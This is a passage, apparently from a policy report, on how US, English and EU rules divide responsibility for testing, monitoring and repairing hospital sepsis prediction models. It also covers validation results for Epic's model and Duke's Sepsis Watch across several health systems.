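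Device status can also slow repairs. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is sensible for a hip implant, but it gives the developer of a model that needs retraining every year a reason to leave an outdated version in place.

Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by letting manufacturers agree on some updates with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The developer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

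Suppose a sepsis model has a plan that permits yearly retraining on each hospital's patients. The plan requires a test on recent local patients left out of the training data, and it forbids release if sensitivity falls below 60% or PPV below 20%. One year the retrained model reaches 66% sensitivity and 23% PPV, so the developer can release it. The next year sensitivity is 70% but PPV is only 17%, so the developer must keep the old version or try again. If the developer wants the model to start reading nurses' notes, which the plan doesn't mention, it has to go back to the FDA.

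Such a plan allows the developer to update a model, but being allowed to retrain it every year doesn't by itself require the developer to do so. A hospital also needs to know when a new version arrives, since the hospital's own threshold may no longer suit the new version's scores.

### The disclosure rule and its withdrawal

The second set of duties comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of American hospitals use certified products. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every hospital, whether or not the FDA regards a model as a device.

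ONC used this reach in a 2024 rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, developers whose certified software offers a predictive tool have had to give its users 31 facts about it, which the rule calls source attributes. This list, often compared to a nutrition label or called a model card, covers who built and paid for the tool, what it is and isn't for, its known risks, its training data, its test results and the plans for maintaining it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the list must be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. The developer must also manage the tool's risks and keep both the risk management and the list up to date.

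The rule didn't set a minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by honestly describing a poor model. Even such a description could have helped the buyers of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, which came out years before the rule. A statement that the developer had counted billed cases would have given them a reason to test the model against their own definition of sepsis.

In its next major deregulatory rule, HTI-5, ONC proposed removing the model card requirements completely. The proposal, summarised in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would also have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still removes the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the duties to manage risk and keep the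 information current are going too. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, apart from a few provisions that follow on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The $1.55 billion in savings is a total for all future years and comes from the whole rule, of which the model cards are one part. Pennic gives the annual saving as $108.1 million from 2027, and dividing that by the 7% discount rate gives roughly $1.55 billion. The estimate covers developers' costs, but a hospital that now has to get the same facts from each vendor will have costs of its own.

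ONC gave three reasons for dropping the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The first reason is surely true, since an emergency doctor with 15 patients isn't going to read about training data. But most public comments on this point opposed the withdrawal, and some commenters explained that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and check models. A stewardship committee might open a card only twice, before approving the model and when something goes wrong, and still find it useful.

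The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system companies, was happier. It said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement doesn't mention model cards.

The argument that safety is the FDA's job holds up for sepsis alerts, provided the agency enforces its own guidance. It is weaker for slower predictions such as the care-management score, which may be exempt from device regulation. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case in arguing that the non-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for such tools. A developer that wants the decision-support exemption must still let clinicians review the basis for the tool's advice. The FDA's recommendations for doing this cover the intended use, inputs, training data and test results, and overlap heavily with the old model card.

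But the overlap leaves out maintenance. A developer can satisfy the fourth criterion with a good description of how it tested the model in 2023, and the criterion doesn't require it to check the model again in 2026. HTI-1 did require developers to keep their risk management and test information current. Hospitals with enough bargaining power can ask for this in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system may get all 31 items and a new set with every update, while a small-town hospital that rents its record system will probably get whatever its larger neighbour negotiated.

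### What the FDA is asking about generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which asks who should monitor them. The paper doesn't cover ordinary sepsis scores, but the two types of product are starting to overlap. UC San Diego's later version of COMPOSER, for instance, uses a language model when a score is uncertain.

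The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how badly an error could hurt someone. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: the software only informs, directs an action, takes an action under supervision, or acts alone. The developer only partly controls this level. A hospital can attach a preselected order to a score that only informs, as the health system in Arkansas did with its lactate test, and the same model then directs an action.

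For the period after sale, the FDA suggests repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others.

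The methods find different faults, which matters for that division. Suppose a developer tests its product every month on the same 1,000 stored cases. If the results get worse, the product has probably changed, and the developer is well placed to find out how. But if a hospital's laboratory changes a code, the stored cases still contain the old one and the results stay the same. Catching that fault requires recent data from the hospital. A developer could catch it, but only with access to the hospital's records and somebody there to explain them.

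Generative AI also weakens the claim that the developer is the one party able to repair a model. Many companies build medical products on a general-purpose language model that they rent from another firm. If that firm updates its model, the medical product can change suddenly without any action by its maker. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes and suggests that change control plans might cover some of them. It also raises the idea that the firm supplying the underlying model could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file, which device makers could refer to in their applications. Such a file would help the FDA's reviewers, but it wouldn't enable device makers to repair a model they don't control.

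The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this, because no set of tests can cover everything that people might type into an open-ended system, and some faults will appear only in use. But the trade protects patients only if the monitoring happens and the agency can act on the results. Companies will probably be less eager to pay for monitoring three years later than they were to start selling early.

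Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said before that evidence gathered after sale could make up for gaps in the evidence beforehand, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to allow this. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Current quality rules require new testing after release when a product's design changes, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. She also criticises the FDA for leaving out the more basic question of how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance for a product whose answers vary. Without that definition, neither the developer nor the hospital could tell when the product had got worse.

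Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The paper is neither a rule nor draft guidance. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA expressly left open whether its existing powers would be enough.

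## The view that responsibility should be divided in advance

When the FDA asked how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should share the monitoring of generative AI, it assumed that no single party could do all of it. The same is true of an ordinary sepsis model, because clinicians, hospitals and developers each control something the others don't. Proponents of dividing responsibility therefore propose that each party be responsible for what it controls, and that the parties write down the division before the model goes live.

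Before launch, nobody knows which fault will occur, so everyone has some reason to agree to fair terms. After a patient dies, each party knows which reading of the agreement would suit it. Monitoring also takes staff, and a hospital can budget for them only if it knows in advance that monitoring is its duty.

Making each party responsible for what it controls is harder when control is shared. Epic recommends a starting threshold, for example, but the hospital picks the final number. A party can also escape responsibility by giving up control. A developer that left every setting to its customers could claim to be responsible for hardly anything. A sensible division would require a party that hands over a choice to also provide what the other side needs to make it. A developer that leaves the threshold to hospitals would have to give them the figures they need to choose one.

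### What the AMA proposes

The AMA, the largest physicians' group in the United States, published its own framework for dividing responsibility on October 29, 2026. AMA policy from 2018 had already called for exploring the legal implications of health care AI, including liability. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes the framework as covering decisions, actions and failures that involve clinical AI.

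Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework, an issue brief, gives physicians, developers and deploying organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm to patients. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. On that reasoning, a doctor would be responsible for how she uses a model's score in treatment, the developer for the model's design and testing, and the health system for setting up and maintaining it.

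*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which a customer may have to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues. These clauses can undo the division of responsibility. If a developer accepts responsibility for choosing a bad training target, but the hospital has promised to pay whatever the developer owes, the hospital pays for a choice it didn't make and the developer has less reason to choose carefully.

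In November the AMA went further and adopted a policy calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it still injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for any harmful errors that result.

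How well doctors are protected depends largely on the words "as intended", because the developer usually writes the statement of intended use. If the statement requires doctors to examine the patient before acting on an alert, a doctor who accepts alerts without looking gets no protection, so doctors still have a reason to check. But a developer could also require the physician to verify every input, which no emergency doctor has time to do. Almost nobody would then be using the product as intended, and the protection would be worthless. Such a law would need its own definition of reasonable use.

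Required use is no easier to define. The preselected lactate order in Arkansas, for example, is neither compulsory nor quite optional. A doctor on a ward with a sepsis alert gets it whether she wants it or not.

The AMA represents one of the interested parties. It called liability a top concern for physicians in its comments on the federal government's 2025 AI plan, and its November policy would shift much of that liability to others. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, suggested in an interview with TechNation that manufacturers and software developers have their own obvious motive for wanting liability to fall on the end user.

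Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard for a hospital to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. If lawmakers gave each group what it asked for, a model that looked low-risk, as the care-management score would have, could easily end up with nobody monitoring it.

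The AMA may still be right that physicians can't check a model's accuracy by themselves, but its claim is weaker when the doctor could have checked the patient and didn't.

The three parties are roles, and one person or organisation can hold more than one, as Duke does. A 2024 AMA brief on state policy notes that physicians can be developers, deployers or end users. A doctor who buys a model for her own practice takes on a health system's duties as well as a clinician's.

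### Two safety cases in England

England already divides responsibility for health software in general through two standards issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each party must produce a clinical safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for its stated use.

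Each organisation starts with a hazard log, where it lists the ways the software could harm a patient, rates each one by severity and likelihood, and records how it will reduce the risk. It also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in this kind of risk management, to oversee the process.

The manufacturer of a sepsis model might list the hazard "score too low because a blood test is missing". To reduce the risk, it makes the software display a warning when a result hasn't arrived. A warning is useless if nobody responds to it, so the manufacturer describes the remaining risk to the hospital in its safety case. In its own safety case, the hospital states who receives the warning and what that person does at night. The hospital also adds hazards the manufacturer couldn't have known about, such as a ward where six nurses share one computer.

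The overlap is useful because the hospital may spot a hazard that the manufacturer missed. The hospital also has to make its own argument, so it can't just say that it trusted the manufacturer. But each organisation judges its own case, and the standards don't require an outside body to approve either one before launch. A hurried hospital could copy most of the manufacturer's document and present it as its own.

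The standards suit sudden changes better than slow ones. A new software version prompts both organisations to revisit their safety cases. If only the patients change, a model can lose accuracy without prompting a review, unless somebody has listed this as a hazard and set a threshold for review.

In 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service there, listed both standards as requirements in its guidance on AI software that writes up consultations. It was also reviewing the standards, so their details may change.

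### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's review before sale. A sepsis model would normally fall into this category.

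The provider must manage risks, govern its training data, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and write instructions for use. After sale it must collect and analyse performance data and correct a system that doesn't comply with the Act. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.

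The Act's rule on input data follows the principle of control almost word for word. A deployer must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. A hospital that maps its own laboratory results has this duty for the mapping.

Under the Act, a hospital or other deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A change doesn't count as substantial if the original provider planned for it and included it in its assessment. Otherwise, local retraining might qualify, and under such a rule Mass General Brigham could have become the provider of its version of Epic's model. A developer that wants customers to retrain its model could therefore keep the provider's role by specifying how they should do it. If it doesn't, its customers could become providers without noticing.

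Hospitals don't have to comply with any of these high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of its high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, so the date for a sepsis model may still change or be dropped. EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but it has no comparable list of duties for the hospitals that use them.

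### When a laboratory changes a unit

A hypothetical fault shows how well these divisions work. A hospital laboratory that has always reported lactate in milligrams per decilitre installs an analyser that reports it in millimoles per litre, and nobody tells the people who run the sepsis model. One millimole per litre is about nine milligrams per decilitre, so a dangerous result that would have appeared as 36 now appears as 4. The model still processes the number as milligrams per decilitre, and in that unit 4 would be a very healthy result. Its scores therefore fall, and fewer septic patients reach the alert threshold.

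A warning about missing data wouldn't help, because the results are arriving on time. Clinicians probably won't notice the problem either, since the patient's chart shows the new number with the new unit and looks correct. The AMA worries about a similar case, reported by Bettelheim, in which a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. A doctor shouldn't answer for the low score here, but she should still answer for her own reading of the chart. If she sees a lactate of 4 millimoles per litre and sends the patient home because the model gave no alert, the unit change is a poor excuse.

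Only the laboratory knew the date of the change, so it could have prevented the fault by giving notice. If the laboratory forgets, the health system should detect the problem with a check that the developer builds, because the developer knows which unit the model expects and the hospital has the live results. The check can be very simple. If the typical lactate has been 14 for two years and is 1.6 on Tuesday, the unit has probably changed.

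Finding a fault quickly makes a large difference. Suppose a hospital sees 50 septic patients a month and a fault cuts the model's sensitivity from 60% to 40%. The model then misses ten more patients a month, or about one every three days. A daily check would probably catch the fault before the second of those patients is missed, whereas 30 could be missed before a quarterly review.

Whoever maintains the link between the laboratory and the model, usually the health system's IT staff, is responsible for the repair. They multiply the new results by nine and recalculate the scores of every patient now in the hospital. The developer's software accepted a whole day of implausible values without flagging them, so the developer should add a check and warn its other customers, some of whom may be about to buy the same analyser.

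The operational owner should tell clinicians about the problem before the repair is finished. She needn't switch the model off, because even at 40% sensitivity it flags 20 of the 50 septic patients, and switching it off would lose those alerts. She might leave it running, tell staff that they can't currently rely on a low score, and ask nurses to screen patients by hand until the scores are right again.

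| Task | England's two standards | EU AI Act, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee the fault | Both parties, in their hazard logs | Provider, through risk management and instructions on input data |
| Detect it | Mainly the hospital, by monitoring the software in use | Deployer, by monitoring and by checking inputs it controls |
| Repair it | Each party corrects its own part and revises its safety case | Provider corrects the product; deployer puts right the inputs it controls |
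| Tell clinicians | Hospital, under its own incident process | No specific duty to warn staff of a fault |

Both sets of rules are good at getting somebody to consider the fault beforehand, but they are less clear about who tells the ward. A hospital would have to add that entry itself, along with one for patients. Agyei proposes a framework that covers patient communication and redress as well as monitoring and investigation, but says that the law doesn't already impose every duty in it. After the unit change, the hospital could find the patients whom a correct score would have flagged, review their care and speak to those who were harmed. The developer lacks the records and the relationship with patients needed to do this.

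### Whether the parties can still blame each other

The main objection to dividing responsibility is that each party can blame the others. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, warns that the parties to a lawsuit "may point to one another as the party at fault" and may also have contracts that move liability between them.

Each of them could argue that someone else was responsible for catching the unit change. The laboratory manager never received a list of the models that use her results. The IT director expected the software to reject a lactate value that no real patient would have. The correct unit is on page 40 of the developer's documentation. All three accounts are true, and a family could spend years finding out which of them settles who is responsible.

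Dividing responsibility in writing removes some of these excuses. If the document requires the laboratory to notify the operational owner two weeks before changing any code or unit, people can check whether the laboratory manager did so. When an entry makes the hospital and the developer "jointly responsible for data quality", though, each can assume that the other is checking. Every task therefore needs one name beside it, even when several people help.

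But no document can list every fault. If the care-management score's developer and the hospital had divided their duties in advance, they probably wouldn't have included a check on whether cost tracked illness, because neither suspected a problem. They could still have made the operational owner responsible for any unlisted problem until she found the right person to take it. That wouldn't have exposed the bias, but a doctor who suspected it would have known whom to tell.

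Having an owner helps because she can act before anyone has settled who was at fault. She can warn the wards while the laboratory and the developer are still discussing the problem, which prevents a dispute over blame from leaving a faulty model running. The parties can still argue in court about who should pay, which is the kind of finger-pointing Cohen describes.

The model's owner also has no authority outside her own organisation. She can't order the developer to write a patch, so the agreement has to give her a contact there and a deadline for a reply. At the small-town hospital that rents its record system from a large neighbour, the only person able to switch off the model worked for the neighbour. Such a hospital needs its own model owner, with the right to have the model turned off for its patients without the neighbour's consent.

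The AMA advises health systems adopting AI to establish executive accountability within a governance framework. Unlike a head nurse, an executive can pay for an analyst and make the laboratory follow the notice rule. But the executive is unlikely to know that Monday's lactates were in the wrong unit, and if the hospital names only an executive as responsible, the person who notices the fault at two in the morning may have nobody to call.

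## Whether a model that works in one hospital works in the next

An agreement that assigns each task to one named party has to settle who tests the model before launch. If the model's accuracy varies between hospitals, someone at each hospital has to test it; otherwise, the developer can test it once and vouch for it everywhere. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, favored local testing. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) quotes him telling a conference that "you actually need to validate it in the situation in which it's being used".

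### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model has had the most thorough test. Wong and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 adult visits at four health systems, starting when each switched it on, and counted 7,401 cases of sepsis. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large academic hospital, Emory six hospitals of different kinds, and MetroHealth one safety-net hospital. The table compares the four systems, each at the cutoff score that caught 60% of its septic patients.

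| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits flagged (approximate) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

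Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so buyers got roughly what it promised. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1's PPV was only 7% to 14%. Version 2 still did fairly well on predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. But all four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own patients, whereas version 1 used the same formula everywhere. The study therefore can't separate the effect of Epic's new design from the effect of the tuning.

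The workload differed far more than one might expect from the AUROCs. To catch the same share of septic patients, Michigan would have to flag nearly one visit in five, and MetroHealth one in twenty.

The 60% excludes more septic patients at some hospitals than at others. In a patient's first hour, version 2 can't give a reliable score until a complete blood count, a routine test, comes back. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so out of every 100 septic patients, the model caught 54 of the 90 included at Emory and 42 of the 70 included at Michigan. Much of this gap may depend on how quickly each hospital draws blood and runs the test, which Epic doesn't control.

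### Copying another hospital's threshold

A hospital that copies another hospital's alert threshold will find out quickly if it is too low, but may never find out if it is too high. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, alerts would have multiplied and staff would have complained within days. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's septic patients. Nurses there would probably have welcomed the fewer alerts, and nothing on their screens would have shown them the extra missed cases.

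Epic's suggested starting point of 25 wouldn't have suited everyone either, because it is well above the score Michigan needed for 60% sensitivity and below the scores the other three needed. A busy hospital could still easily leave the threshold at 25.

### Why sicker hospitals get worse figures

Michigan and OHSU, where version 2 had the lowest AUROCs, treat many of the most complicated patients. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), a research letter, found a similar pattern for version 1. The letter compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 visits between January 2020 and June 2022, and found that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. According to Malcom, the researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very ill patient's other problems, and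 that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less sick.

Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of three traits that tend to occur together, and nearly all of the data come from the Covid-19 pandemic. The explanation still fits what Dutta and colleagues found inside Mass General Brigham. When they tested how well version 2 predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis is harder to distinguish in intensive care because most patients there already have abnormal blood pressure or failing organs, while many emergency patients have only minor injuries.

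The mix of patients can therefore change the AUROC even when the model is equally good for each kind of patient. Imagine a model that ranks a septic patient above 75% of the other admitted patients and above 97% of the people sent home from the emergency department. If two-thirds of the patients without sepsis go home, the AUROC is

(1/3 × 0.75) + (2/3 × 0.97) = 0.90

If only one-third go home, it is 0.82. These figures happen to be close to those for Emory and Michigan. The typical visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth and about 22 hours at Michigan, so Emory and MetroHealth probably had many more easy cases. MetroHealth's 0.92 doesn't show that the model would work any better on its wards than on Michigan's.

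*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes similar variation between the departments of another hospital. In its emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Only lactate was linked to sepsis in all nine departments. Sample size may explain part of the gap, since smaller departments yield fewer significant results. Simple scores with fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables were less strongly linked to sepsis. The accuracy of machine-learning models was steadier, which is somewhat encouraging for moving a model between hospitals.

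### Who chooses the definition of sepsis

Mass General Brigham ran its version of the model in silent mode from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues then evaluated it against three definitions of sepsis, using the same 198,494 visits for each. The PPVs below use thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
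|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and Epic's training target | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A salesman could accurately quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85. The salesman's figure uses SEP-1, which counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3 and therefore gives a lower PPV. The 0.94 does not reflect that difference.

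Epic chose the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and federal agencies chose the ones used for quality reports and surveillance. The health system still has to choose one for judging the model, and it should do so before anyone sees the results, so that no one is tempted to pick the most flattering one. The choice should depend on what the alert is for. A hospital that wants to start antibiotics sooner might prefer the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ failure and so excludes many patients who turned out not to have an infection. Epic could fairly object that the model wasn't trained to predict that target. Reporting results under all three definitions, as Mass General Brigham did, is sensible, since most of the effort goes into collecting the scores.

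### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

The best evidence that a model can work in another hospital comes from Sepsis Watch, which Duke trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC at Summa in 2020 and 2021 ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in two earlier tests on Duke's own patients.

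Many of the researchers work at Duke, and they tested the model only in emergency departments, where these models tend to look best. The result is still impressive for a five-year-old model used in another state. It is also evidence against the assumption that every hospital must retrain a model. The researchers point out that retraining takes extra expertise, staff and computing.

But in an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues set the threshold at each site to give a PPV of 20%. The model then caught 76% of septic patients at the main department in Akron but only 27% at Green, a standalone department, even though Green had the highest AUROC of the four sites.

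The model's ability to rank patients carried over to Ohio, but its usefulness as an alarm varied from one department to the next. Duke could vouch for the ranking, but staff at Green would have to find out for themselves that, at a tolerable rate of false alarms, the model missed nearly three-quarters of septic patients. Even good ranking can't be taken for granted, since *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis research, notes that results like these "remain uncommon".

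Version 2 of Epic's model may also work reasonably well at a new hospital without retraining. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version at Tufts Medicine, and its AUROC of 0.86 per stay falls within the range Wong reported for four tuned versions. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of septic patients with a PPV of 14.5%. The tuned version at Mass General Brigham had a PPV of 20% at about the same sensitivity. Neither team ran both versions on the same patients, so the difference in PPV could come from the tuning, the patients or the methods.

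### How a hospital tests a model on its own patients

An analyst who wants to validate a sepsis model locally begins by choosing the patients. If the alert will go to ward nurses, she should test it on admitted patients, because including thousands of people sent home from the emergency department would raise the AUROC even if the model worked no better on the ward. She then writes a database query that applies the chosen definition of sepsis to label each visit as sepsis or not and record when the sepsis began. She also reads some charts to check that the query works, as the team at Mass General Brigham did with 35 charts.

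Next she runs the model in silent mode, which tests it on data as they arrive, with some results late or missing. Silent mode also keeps the alerts from affecting which patients count as septic. A live alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic, and so partly cause the outcome it predicted, as may have happened at San Diego. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of live alerts. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on having an alert. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small.

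Preparing a model for a silent run can expose more basic faults. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run AI on medical scans. A model has to pass a silent run before clinicians see its output. An audit of models awaiting that run found several with missing files and one whose documentation listed the wrong type of scan. Neither problem would have shown up in a published accuracy figure. The team warns that its own accuracy estimates "should not be assumed to transfer".

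The analyst must also decide whether to score whole stays or individual predictions, and she can compare her results only with those of hospitals that made the same choice. Scored by stay, the AUROC was 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at Tufts. For predictions about the next eight hours, it was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and 0.62 at Tufts. Much of this larger gap probably comes from method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which left out any accuracy the model gained from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

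Checking a sepsis model also involves comparing its results across groups of patients. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found similar accuracy for men and women and across racial groups, but large differences by age. At a threshold of 25, about a third of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis got a false alarm, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those under 34. The model caught 67% of septic patients in the older group and 35% in the younger one. The 35% is a rough figure because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, but a hospital with many young patients would want to look into it.

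The last step is to work out how many alerts staff would receive at each threshold. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms. At that threshold, the model would have flagged about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, of whom about 29 had sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best score was 18, so even a single health system might want more than one threshold. At Summa's main emergency department, raising the Sepsis Watch threshold from 0.1 to 0.6 cut alerts from 147 a day to 29, and the model still identified 84% of septic patients. Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the final threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians judge whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

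A small hospital may not have enough patients to test a model well. Two critical access hospitals (a federal category for small, remote hospitals) in the Mass General Brigham system together recorded 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If a model flags 60 of 100 septic patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

### When the hospital retrains the model

A health system that retrains a model, as Mass General Brigham did, takes over part of the developer's job. If the retrained model does badly on some group of patients, the cause could be Epic's design or the health system's mapping and training. Epic can vouch for its method but not for a model it didn't train. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2, so there could be dozens of these retrained models.

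Retraining a model on a hospital's own records can fit it to the hospital's mistakes as well as its patients. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers usually apply it, a patient counts as septic only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a hospital tends to overlook sepsis in elderly patients without a fever, its records will show many of these patients as not septic, and a model trained on those records will learn to give them low scores. If the hospital then validates the model against the same definition, those low scores will count as correct. The care-management score had a similar fault, since it treated low spending as a sign of good health.

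The Trump America AI Act, a US legislative discussion draft from March 2026, could treat an organisation that "substantially modif[ies]" an AI system as its developer, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. If both the original developer and the modifier contributed to the harm, an injured patient could recover the full amount from either. The law firm says this raises questions for health systems that fine-tune clinical tools. If the draft became law, it could discourage hospitals from retraining a model even when retraining would make it safer.

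### The case for outside laboratories

An outside tester could help both the small hospital with too few patients and the large one that might repeat its own mistakes. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), leaders of CHAI, the coalition that later wrote guidance with the Joint Commission, proposed that independent laboratories test models for hospitals across the country. They argued that the country had no public way to evaluate health AI objectively and keep assessing it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they suggested starting with a few laboratories trying different approaches, and also considered government-run, commercial and local ones.

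Pooling patients would make the results much more precise. A laboratory with 100 septic patients from each of ten hospitals could estimate a model's overall sensitivity to within about three percentage points, while a single hospital with 100 could estimate it only to within about ten. The laboratory could also run rival models on the same patients. Valan and colleagues couldn't compare Sepsis Watch with Epic's model because they didn't have access to Epic's, and getting it would have required more contracts and possibly cost more. A laboratory could also have found that version 1 of Epic's model relied on antibiotic orders, or that the care-management score underestimated illness in Black patients, before hundreds of hospitals had to find out for themselves.

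But a laboratory can't test conditions specific to each hospital, such as how it maps its data, how quickly it returns blood counts, what threshold it sets and which nurse answers the alert. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* concedes that the algorithms a national network approved would "likely fall short" if the network ignored local needs and workflows. It also sees problems with the alternatives, since small hospitals couldn't afford their own laboratories and laboratories run by large AI developers would be ethically awkward. CHAI's answer in *Building Trust in Health AI* was that laboratories would complement local validation and monitoring. That is the right division of the work, but a hospital short of analysts would be tempted to skip its own test once a laboratory had approved the model.

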